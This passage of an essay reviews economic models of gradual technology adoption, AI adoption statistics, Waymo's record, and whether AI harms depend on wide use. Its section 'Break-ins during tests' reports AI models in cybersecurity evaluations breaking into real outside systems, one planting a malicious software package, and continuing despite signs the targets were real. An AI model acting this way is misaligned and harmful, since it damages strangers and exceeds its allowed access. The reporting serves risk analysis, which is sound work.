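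Gans then runs the same model with learning by waiting, called "lab learning" in the draft. If adoption is reversible, learning doesn't affect the first-period decision, because the evidence will arrive whether or not people adopt the technology, and they can stop using it when it does. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should wait. This matches Acemoglu and Lensman's result.

Besides learning how to use a technology safely, society can prepare by building defences before a harm appears, as Gans suggests. One example is a time-stamped archive of historical records, which people could use to detect later forgeries. If people learn about harms by using the technology, better defences weaken the case for rushing, because discovering the harm early is less useful. Better defences also weaken the case for delay if people learn by waiting and adoption is irreversible. Gans also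 recommends funding alternative designs, since society can't switch to a safer version of a technology if nobody has developed one.

### Limiting speed when the firm knows more

In both of these models, the planner has only one way of learning and knows what it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who does not know how quickly, or from what, a firm will learn about its own technology. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It also wants to expand more than society would like, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes part of the harm. It can increase the scale of the technology or hold it steady, but cannot reduce it.

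The regulator could respond with taxes, a fixed ceiling or a more complicated scheme. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it controlled the firm and had only its own information. That amount becomes the cap for the period, and the firm pays nothing as long as it stays below the cap. The cap rises faster after good news and can stay where it is after bad news.

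They prove that no other scheme gives a better guarantee, whatever the firm learns and however its interests differ from society's in the ways they allow. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator cannot do better than the path it would have chosen itself, so no scheme can guarantee more than that. The speed limit achieves this because a firm that expands up to the cap follows the regulator's chosen path. If a firm that is keener than society to expand chooses to go slower, it must have a strong reason, such as private bad news, and society would want it to slow down too. A tax could undermine this guarantee by making the firm's decision to stop depend on something other than danger.

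Among schemes with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never later want to replace, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. This is useful because a firm that expects the rules to change may behave differently to influence the new ones.

The guarantee covers only the worst case. The scheme may not be best on average, and a regulator with a good idea of what the firm will learn might do better with a different one. The theorem also doesn't give a number for the cap. To set it, the regulator must still judge how dangerous the technology is and how much it can learn at each scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say who should set the cap or how to enforce it.

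Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains why they prefer a firm cap to relying on a good record. It assumes that learning happens only through expansion, and recommends a fixed fee with a hard limit on scale. They worry about "weak optimism", in which each step without a disaster can reassure a firm just enough to take the next one, even though a regulator with the same evidence would stop. With a tax on each step but no limit, society's worst-case losses have no upper bound. This is a danger for technologies whose main risk is a rare catastrophe.

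### Slowness without learning

Delay can help even if people learn nothing about the danger in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that a harmful technology can become safe over time, as governments write laws or scientists develop something like a vaccine. Waiting then gives people time to build protection as well as to learn, which is close to the original safety claim. An adaptive speed limit still gives the best guarantee, provided the regulator accounts for this added protection when setting it.

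Extra time leads to better protection only if somebody uses it to work on safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when AI developers should do safety research if stronger models would make them better at it. Early research protects more of the development that follows, but some of it may be out of date when later models arrive. Postponing it is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and the early findings would have lost much of their value. In one of the paper's examples, even a threefold rise in productivity did not change the best time to start.

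Some harms come from the speed of adoption itself. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models workers who lose their jobs to AI and must pass through a retraining system with limited capacity. AI eventually takes over 35% of work whether it spreads slowly or quickly. Annual displacement peaks at 2.6% of the workforce when the diffusion time is 14.6 years, and at nearly 9% when it is 4.4 years. With faster diffusion, the queue for retraining grows much longer and more people give up, so the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% to 26%.

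Faster adoption also brings the economic gains forward, so it can still be worthwhile. Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster transition benefits society overall only if AI eventually raises labour productivity by more than 7.2%. Estimates based on OECD work range from about 4% to 9%, so the gain may or may not be large enough. The threshold falls to 3.8% if AI replaces 25% of jobs instead of 35%. Nobody has measured the capacity of the whole retraining system, so Levy Yeyati had to assume it.

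In this case, unlike the others, slower adoption would reduce the harm even if everyone knew about it in advance. Employers have little reason to slow down on their own, because they pay none of the cost that displacing a worker imposes on the others in the queue. At the peak of the slower transition, each additional displaced worker costs those others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings.

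### The assumptions behind the disagreement

| Model | How people learn | Can people undo adoption? | Conclusion | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Not always | Adopt gradually over decades | The danger becomes known even if few people use the technology |
| Gans | By use | Yes in one case, no in the other | Adopt quickly if people can stop | Small trials reveal little |
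| Koh and Sanguanmoo | By use and by waiting | No | Cap the rate of expansion | The firm is keener to expand than society |

These conclusions suit different harms, so they conflict less than they seem to. CFCs are the closest match to Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because chemists predicted the damage from theory and nobody could recover the gases already released. Vioxx was closer to Gans's reversible case, since patients could stop taking it, but a trial revealed the harm, so millions of people didn't need to take the drug for the harm to be discovered. Asbestos combined the worst features of both, because the cancers could be discovered only through use and decades of waiting, and the material was hard to remove.

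Whether people learn by waiting or by use can also depend on whose decision it is. With thalidomide, the United States learned by waiting, but the world as a whole learned by use.

Irreversibility matters in all three models, and people can reduce it directly. In Acemoglu and Lensman's rule, the belief that the technology is harmful and the chance of getting stuck affect the planner's decision only through their product, so halving either one has the same effect. With their numbers, the belief takes about 16 quiet years to fall from 20% to 10%. A school that keeps its textbooks and sets some exams by hand, or a hospital whose staff still practise working without the new system, might reduce the risk by as much in far less time.

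## How fast AI is spreading

Measures of AI adoption differ widely. In mid-2026, one put the share of working-age Americans who use AI at 33% and another put it at 62%, while AI assisted only about 6% of working hours. People who expect AI to take decades to transform society and people who expect it to take a few years can each cite some of these figures as support.

### The case for slow diffusion

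In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case by distinguishing the release of an AI product from its use. A company can put a new product on billions of devices overnight, but people still need time to change how they work and to learn what the product gets wrong.

By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, but most of them used it rarely. Narayanan and Kapoor quote an estimate that it assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They conclude that, depending on the measure, AI may have spread much more slowly than the personal computer.

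Organisations change even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite David's history of factory electrification and expect that AI, too, will bring its benefits only after firms have reorganised, including how they hire and train people. Each industry may have to find its own arrangements by experiment, because much of the knowledge in an organisation is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. An AI system that has learned how one insurer actually handles claims may have to start again at another insurer, and privacy rules can stop the two insurers from pooling their data.

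Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 high-consequence uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these uses still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because complicated models fail in ways that testers do not foresee.

Their main example is a tool from Epic, a company that sells software for hospital records. It was supposed to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the test data it could "predict" sepsis partly from a doctor having already started treatment.

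This example is better evidence that such tools should spread slowly than that they actually do. Hundreds of American hospitals had the sepsis tool before University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of it in 2021. Another of their examples, automated trading, has the same weakness. It probably contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, and regulators tightened the rules that halt trading only after the crash. In both cases, a high-consequence use had spread widely before anyone imposed the safety limit.

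By November 2026 the argument had changed somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to be widely available. They still think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. This version is harder to refute because no new AI achievement counts against it.

Kapoor and colleagues also want to loosen some of the limits they describe. They ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If such reforms succeed, AI will spread faster in the uses where caution has protected people most. Kapoor and colleagues would rely less on delay and more on resilience, which is society's ability to absorb and recover from harm.

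### Counting users

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to DoNews (2026), a Chinese technology site relaying a Bloomberg report, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by early December, over 100 million of them paying. An OpenAI manager said that 200 million had joined within two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

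ChatGPT reached a billion users faster than Facebook did, though news reports differ on how long Facebook took. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives six years, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives eight and a half. Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004, admitted the general public in September 2006 and announced a billion users in October 2012, so the two figures are probably measured from different openings. ChatGPT was faster on either figure, even though Facebook was counting monthly users, which is an easier target than weekly users.

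Estimates for whole populations come mainly from Microsoft. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the share of the world's working-age people who use AI rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site, reports that the share reached 18.8% in the second quarter. That is about a billion people, fewer than the number of users OpenAI now claims for ChatGPT alone. But OpenAI's figure is several months newer and includes teenagers and pensioners, and some people have more than one account.

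The two American figures differ by even more. Microsoft's estimate for the second quarter of 2026 is 33.0%, whereas a national survey found 61.8%. Microsoft estimates how many people used certain AI websites and apps. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that this omits AI features inside other software, including the office programs where many people first encounter them. The survey asks people whether they use generative AI, so it can include users of those features and people who rarely use a chatbot.

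AI can reach people who never decided to adopt it. Google puts AI-written summaries above many of its search results. These summaries had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026). Most of these people were just searching the web, but they were still exposed to the summaries' mistakes.

Early adoption of personal agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf by, for example, sending emails or buying things, has also been fast. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is between 2% and 3% of the two countries' population. Setting up an agent doesn't show that someone trusts it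 with anything important, and Meta could offer Muse to people who already used its other products.

### How much people use it

The most detailed American figures come from a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey, which collects about 5,000 online responses a quarter from adults aged 18 to 64. A commercial company recruits the respondents from a panel of about 15 million people, who are not a random sample of Americans. The researchers set targets for age, education, income and other characteristics, then weight the answers to match the government's main labour survey.

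People who answer online surveys for money may be unusually comfortable with technology, but any resulting bias is probably not large. The survey's estimate of ChatGPT use was close to that of another survey, which picked addresses at random and included people without internet access.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports results for use at work, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports them for use of any kind. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, adds the figures for hours.

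| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which it helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

*The two series on hours cover roughly the same period.*

Narayanan and Kapoor quoted an estimate of the share of working hours in which people use AI, and it now looks too low. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, estimates 1% to 7% for late 2024, twice the earlier range. Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point still holds, because almost half of workers use AI for their job, but they use it for only about a sixteenth of all workers' combined hours. If all those hours belong to people who used it in the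 past week, each of them uses it for about six hours in a 40-hour week. That weekly average has barely changed since 2024, so most of the growth in hours came from new users.

AI use also varies among people who do the same work. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick and colleagues showed workers up to ten tasks typical of their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but the share exceeded 70% in only one occupation in six and for no individual task. Workers doing the same task could mostly have used the same chatbots, so a lack of AI capability can't explain why so many didn't.

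The time AI saves may not change what a firm produces, at least at first. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a study of Korean workers, found that AI saved users 3.8% of their time, which they mostly used to work less intensely.

Hours are becoming a less reliable measure, though. A worker who asks a chatbot questions all afternoon records several hours of use, while one who gives an agent a task and goes home records a few minutes. OpenAI instead counts how much text its models generate. Its *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top tenth of its business customers generate 8.3 times as much per active user as typical ones, and that the gap is widening. Much of that text may be of little use, but if agents produced it, measuring hours would miss almost all of the gap.

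### Firms, sectors and countries

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, report that the share of US employers telling the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. The next month the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to 17%. Because the new question was broader, the jump does not mean that adoption almost doubled in a month. The share reached 24% in October 2026.

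Surveys that count firms find much lower AI adoption than surveys that count workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, put adoption at the end of 2025 at about 18% of firms but 41% of workers. A third survey, of senior managers, implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, according to TechInformed. Most firms are small, but most workers are not employed by the smallest ones, so a count of firms gives little weight to the large companies that tend to adopt first. A firm can also count as an adopter when only a few of its staff use AI, and an owner may not know that employees are using chatbots on their own.

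Adoption varies widely by industry. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024, compared with nearly half of such firms in information and communication. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared figures like these with a survey of European workers and found a correlation of 0.86 across 303 combinations of industry and country. Firms and workers therefore largely agree on where AI use is higher, though the levels they report may differ.

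In the United States, Bick and colleagues found that AI use was highest in management, business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve equipment or direct contact with people. Clerical workers used AI less than predicted from what it could do for them, possibly because of privacy and compliance rules, while workers with a lot of autonomy used it more. These differences suggest that adoption depends on whether workers are allowed to use AI as well as on what it can do.

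Differences between countries are just as large. According to Eurostat, 20% of EU firms were using AI by 2025, ranging from 42% in Denmark to about 5% in Romania. Microsoft's figures, as reported by ifeng, show that 64.3% of individuals in Singapore used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 40.6% in South Korea and 24.7% in Japan. The United States ranked 21st. The average was 28.8% in richer countries and 16.2% in poorer ones, and the gap was widening. AI reached almost every country within months, so the adoption lag has nearly vanished. Large differences in use remain, however, as they did with older technologies.

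Business adoption may also widen gaps between firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), based on records from ChatGPT, suggests that larger firms, and those that rely more on assets such as software and research, adopt AI earlier and are better placed to fit it into their work. It describes adoption as only the beginning of deployment, because firms are still working out where to use AI.

### The current pace as a diffusion time

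If adoption follows a logistic curve, two data points are enough to estimate the diffusion time. In the table, adoption is assumed to eventually reach every person, firm or working hour.

| Measure | Change | Implied diffusion time |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, any use | 51.9% to 61.8% in a year | 11 years |
| American workers, use for their job | 35.1% to 45.2% in a year | 10 years |
| American firms | 17% to 24% in 11 months | 9 years |
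| EU firms | 13.5% to 20% in a year | 9 years |
| World's working-age people | 16.3% to 18.8% in half a year | 13 years |
| American working hours | 4.1% to 6.3% in about 21 months | 17 years |

*Calculated from the figures of Bick and colleagues, Esposito and Zhang, Eurostat, Microsoft, ifeng and FRED Blog.*

Most of these times are shorter than the 15 to 30 years most common in Grübler's samples, but they are close to the 12 years in which cars replaced horses. They would be shorter if some people never adopt AI. If adoption stops at 80% of adults, for example, the first figure falls from 11 years to about 7. The estimate for hours is the least certain, because nobody knows what share of work AI will eventually assist, and growth on this measure has hardly begun.

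It is hard to tell whether adoption is accelerating. The odds of using AI for any purpose grew at an annual rate of about 50% both before and after the spring of 2025. For use at work, the annual rate seems to have risen from about 11% before that spring to 53% after it. But most of that apparent acceleration comes from a single survey wave in late 2024, when use at work dipped to 31.0%. Measured from that wave, the earlier rate is about 45%.

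### Computers, the internet and the choice of start date

Bick, Blandin and Deming compared generative AI with earlier technologies by counting years from the first mass-market product. They told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that nearly 40% of American adults had used generative AI after about two years. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer had reached 20% after three. An earlier version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concluded that AI had spread at work "as fast as" the PC. The published version, which has higher estimates of AI use, concludes that AI spread faster.

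Esposito and Zhang, both affiliated with the AI company micro1, use a different starting point for electricity, computers, the internet and AI, counting from the first usable product. They take this to be the Apple II and its rivals in 1977 for computers, the commercial internet in 1995 for the internet, and OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for AI. The table also gives the years since the first mass-market product, which is the IBM PC of 1981 for computers and ChatGPT for AI.

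| Technology and date | Workers using it | Years since first usable product | Years since first mass-market product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1984 | 25% | 7 | 3 |
| Computers, 1993 | 46% | 16 | 12 |
| Internet, 2001 | 42% | 6 | 6 |
| Generative AI, mid-2026 | 45% | 7 | 3.5 |

The same 1984 survey of computer use therefore falls in year three by one count and year seven by the other. AI has spread at work about as fast as the internet if we count from GPT-2, as Esposito and Zhang do, and considerably faster if we count from ChatGPT. By either count, it has spread faster than the computer. GPT-2 seems too early a starting point, because OpenAI released it in stages for programmers to download and an ordinary office worker could do little with it, whereas people bought an Apple II to do their accounts. But ChatGPT is slightly late, because some programmers and copywriters were already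 paying for AI tools.

Electricity shows how much the starting point can matter when measuring how fast a technology spreads. Esposito and Zhang start from 1896, when the transmission line from Niagara Falls opened. Electric motors supplied a tenth of American factory power eight years later, but that was about 22 years after the Pearl Street power station opened.

AI's low price favours it in these comparisons. The cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, more than $5,000 in today's money, and early internet users needed a computer and a modem. About eleven in twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing, and they use it on phones and computers they already had, over networks that took decades to build. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this makes a raw comparison of users misleading, especially since people who had paid for a PC were likely to use it a lot. User counts also give the same weight to a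 clerk who spent all day at a word processor in 1984 and an accountant who now asks a chatbot one question a week.

AI's low price and the devices people already own explain why it is spreading quickly, but they don't make the spread any slower. It makes sense to allow for the low price when judging how clever or useful AI is. However, the low price also means more people could be harmed before anyone responds, because it removes the delay that high costs caused in the spread of electricity and cars.

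The economy has changed much less than the number of AI users. Esposito and Zhang modelled a large gain in AI efficiency and found that paid working hours would fall by 4.6% if it took effect all at once, but by only about 0.25% if it spread over seven years. American payroll data up to early 2026 show no sudden drop, which counts against a sudden transformation. But Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment.

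### Driverless cars

Of the high-consequence uses of AI, driving has the longest public record. No car finished the American military's first race for driverless vehicles in 2004. Google started the project now called Waymo in 2009, and began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in part of Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast these two decades with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself in hours to play chess better than any human. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harming anyone, but driverless cars have to improve on real roads, and their makers can't put many more cars there until they have some evidence that the last version was safe.

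By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, about twice as many as in April 2025. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. Some bias in Waymo's choice of comparison would be unlikely to reverse such a large difference. Deaths are harder to compare because, at the average American rate, about three people would have died over that distance, which is too few for a reliable estimate of how much safer the cars are.

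Those 270 million miles are also only about as far as Americans drive in 45 minutes, so driverless cars are still on the early, flat part of the adoption curve.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

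Slow diffusion is supposed to make technology safer in roughly this way. The fault appeared while the fleet was small, and regulators restricted the cars before it injured anyone. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only a year earlier, after years on slower streets. The response was also easy to carry out because one company controls every car and can change where they all drive without waiting for old cars to wear out.

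The ban may still lead to more deaths if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too. Waymo's overall record doesn't show whether they are, since most of its miles were probably on city streets. A human driver who misreads a road closure usually takes only one car into it, while a fault in shared software can send in several. A low average crash rate doesn't rule out a rare failure that affects the whole fleet at once.

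Narayanan and Kapoor also use driverless cars to argue that the market rewards caution. They regard Waymo as both the most careful and the most successful of four rivals. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Uber sold its self-driving unit after a fatal crash. Four companies are a small sample, and the punishment came partly from regulators rather than the market. The public could also see who was at fault, which will often be harder when an AI system gives bad advice in private.

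### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

People who expect faster change have a good reply to the comparison with electricity. A sufficiently capable AI system could help to redesign the organisation that uses it, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. It could write the software that connects it to a firm's records, learn the firm's routines by reading its messages, and train the staff. If it can operate a computer as an employee does, the firm may not need to change its systems at all. Each improvement in AI would then shorten the delay before people use the next one. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that takes this idea much further, superintelligent systems direct the rapid construction of a robot economy.

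Some current evidence is consistent with a modest form of this. Personal agents already use a person's existing accounts. Bick and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI use it for more tasks, and that adoption at work seems to lead to adoption at home. They suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, which then benefits people elsewhere. An AI system that explains itself well could reduce that effort.

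New firms are another way round slow organisations because they can build their routines around AI from the start. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10% to 20% more business formation in the industries where AI could help founders most. But this route can take a long time. In Esposito and Zhang's history of computing, American firms that began employing people in 1978 or later held 42% of payroll jobs by 1998.

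Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on how fast AI spreads lie outside the technology. They argue that AI can't overcome these limits just by improving its own design, even if it becomes good at doing so. They also make a separate claim that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it.

Liability is one such limit. When a doctor follows an AI system's advice and a patient dies, a court will have to decide who was responsible, and making the system more capable doesn't resolve that question. Bick and colleagues suggest that liability may help to explain why workers use AI less in tasks that involve care or safety, although many of these tasks are also physical, so a chatbot couldn't do them anyway. A firm could address the problem by insuring itself or by accepting the liability, as Waymo in effect does for its driving,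 but this requires a good safety record, which takes time to build.

Tacit knowledge is probably a weaker barrier than it was in April 2025. An agent with access to a company's meetings and messages could learn a lot that nobody wrote down for it. But the company has to grant that access, and it may not want an outside supplier to have it. Some knowledge also exists only in what people do, such as a good nurse's judgment about which rules to break and when.

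Regulation can be a very strong limit, but only for as long as people choose to keep it. A company can't sell a new drug before the regulator approves it, however intelligent its AI is, and if a side effect takes five years to appear, a faster computer won't necessarily reveal it sooner. But governments can change the rules, and they may do so quickly if they fear falling behind a rival.

A hospital needs approval, contracts and training before it adopts an AI system for diagnosis, but a patient can ask a chatbot on a phone without any of these. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. The essay's division between everyday uses, where adoption is fast, and high-consequence uses, where it is slow, fits organisations that are accountable for their mistakes much better than it fits their patients and clients.

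### What is fast, what is slow and what would settle the dispute

Private use of chatbots has spread quickly by any historical standard, and so has use of AI features in existing products. Agents may spread as quickly, but one count of new accounts is too little evidence to tell. Firms and workers are adopting AI at a pace that a few earlier technologies matched. The share of work that AI does is growing more slowly, and uses that need a regulator's permission are spreading more slowly still. The normal technology view is therefore right about much of the economy, but "decades" overstates how long a new kind of software takes to reach a billion people.

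Better data on how intensively people use AI would help most in deciding between the two views. If the share of working hours assisted by AI keeps growing at its recent rate, it will reach about 10% by mid-2028 and 50% in the late 2030s. A share of 25% in 2028 would suggest that AI was speeding up its own adoption, particularly if the ratio of assisted to unassisted hours grew faster after each improvement in the models. It would also help if surveys counted the work that AI agents do unattended.

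The gap between users and non-users doing the same task can also help show whether AI's capability or organisations are holding back adoption. If limited capability is the obstacle, most of the remaining workers should start using AI as the models improve, even if their employers' rules stay the same. If organisations are the obstacle, better models will mainly make existing users more productive, and adoption will jump where managers or regulators change the rules.

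For high-consequence uses, the best test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view will be cases where AI has clearly become better than people. Their view predicts that hospitals, courts and road regulators will still take years to let AI work unsupervised. If several such institutions went from small trials to general use within a year or two, that would be strong evidence against it. Waymo's return to Californian freeways will be an early example, because the regulator must decide how much evidence to demand from a company that already reports far fewer injuries than human drivers.

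## Whether AI harms wait for wide adoption

Slow adoption does little to prevent harms that a single system or a few people can cause, as nuclear weapons show. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise mainly when people deploy it, so the speed of technical progress does not directly affect safety. Much of the case for relying on slow diffusion depends on this premise.

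### The argument that risk comes from deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor separate a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. They expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely but think people can limit how much power each system gets. An organisation will normally let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

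They also expect markets and regulators to punish carelessness. Accidents mostly hurt people near the system that fails, so a country that adopts AI recklessly harms itself. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, whose dangers fell on their own citizens and provoked a backlash.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a different argument about misuse. A fraudster might use AI to research an employee and then write an email that tricks the employee into giving up a password. A model that sees only the request for the email can't distinguish fraud from marketing. They conclude that training models to refuse harmful requests will always be an unreliable defence, and that most protection has to come from measures such as email filters and secure browsers or, for biological weapons, checks on people who try to buy dangerous materials. This is a good argument about where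 to put defences, but it gives no reason to think that attacks will come only after wide adoption, since one fraudster can start before anyone else in the country uses AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper treatment. This is reasonable for an essay, but it leaves a large gap in any general claim about AI's risks. An army can adopt a technology quickly and in secret, and may want it because it is destructive. The public may then have no early, visible accidents to learn from.

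The word "deployment" is also ambiguous. In a weak sense, a model is deployed whenever it runs, and all of AI's risk comes from deployment because a model that never runs harms nobody. The argument that slow diffusion makes AI safer depends on the stronger claim that risk rises with the number of people who use AI. A company that runs a model once in an internal test has deployed it in the weak sense, but the test does not add to any measure of adoption.

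### Which harms grow with use

| Harm | What mainly determines its scale | Does slow adoption of AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | How many people ask, and how often they act on the answer | Yes, if somebody notices the errors early |
| Dependence | How many people and organisations can no longer work without AI | Yes, but the harm may stay hidden until it is hard to undo |
| Job loss | How fast employers adopt AI | Yes, because displaced workers have longer to find other work |
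| Cyberattack | How many people rely on the system under attack | Only a little |
| Weapons made with AI's help | The attacker's skill and access to materials | Only a little |
| Loss of control over an AI system | What the system can reach | Only a little, and the harm could come before release |

Some harms that grow with use are much easier to notice than others. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms have done. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. Slow adoption would help much less with the second group, because nobody could be sure what to fix.

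Harms that need only one attacker may occur even when few people use AI. Suppose that one user in a million is both willing and able to use AI for a serious attack. The chance of at least one such attacker among n users is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n, which is 63% for a million users and 95% for three million. Three million is about 0.25% of the number of people who now use ChatGPT every week. Slower adoption beyond that point would still reduce the number of attackers, but it would barely delay the first one. Nobody knows the true rate, and a model's safeguards would lower it.

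A cyberattack carried out using AI can harm people who don't use AI themselves. Their exposure depends on how widely the targeted software has spread, and most of it has been spreading for decades. New Yorkers were in a similar position when they walked under high-voltage wires before they had electricity at home.

Wide adoption can still make such a failure worse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss if it misbehaved. They see the concentration of so much control in one system as the bigger problem, and slow diffusion would postpone that concentration.

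### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, AI models harmed outsiders while their developers were testing them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and tried to explain the models' behaviour.

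In each test, the model had to hack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test and left a connection open. The incidents took place over seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

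Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic restarted the run from various points and edited what the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A different model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, stopped its attack after it identified the target as real, but in most reruns it continued.

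These incidents count against the idea that a dangerous system will fail in minor settings before it can do damage in important ones. The models got access to other companies' systems through a mistake, without anyone having decided to trust them with it, and Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

The incidents also give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. Each model was trying to complete its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or pursue other goals. Anthropic thinks that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents, and that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three it studied in depth. These are ordinary engineering remedies, but the developer of an unreleased model has to apply them before the model has any users, so slow diffusion gives no extra time to get them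 right.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI had this problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. The incidents, a small part of such research, show that a model can knowingly risk harming strangers to finish a task, but not that one would try to seize power. When Anthropic rebuilt the test in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The decline is encouraging, although the newer models acted only after stating, correctly in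 this case, that their surroundings were simulated.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private and shows that they are genuine. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The public had not adopted the models that found them, but almost everyone who uses the internet relies on cryptography.

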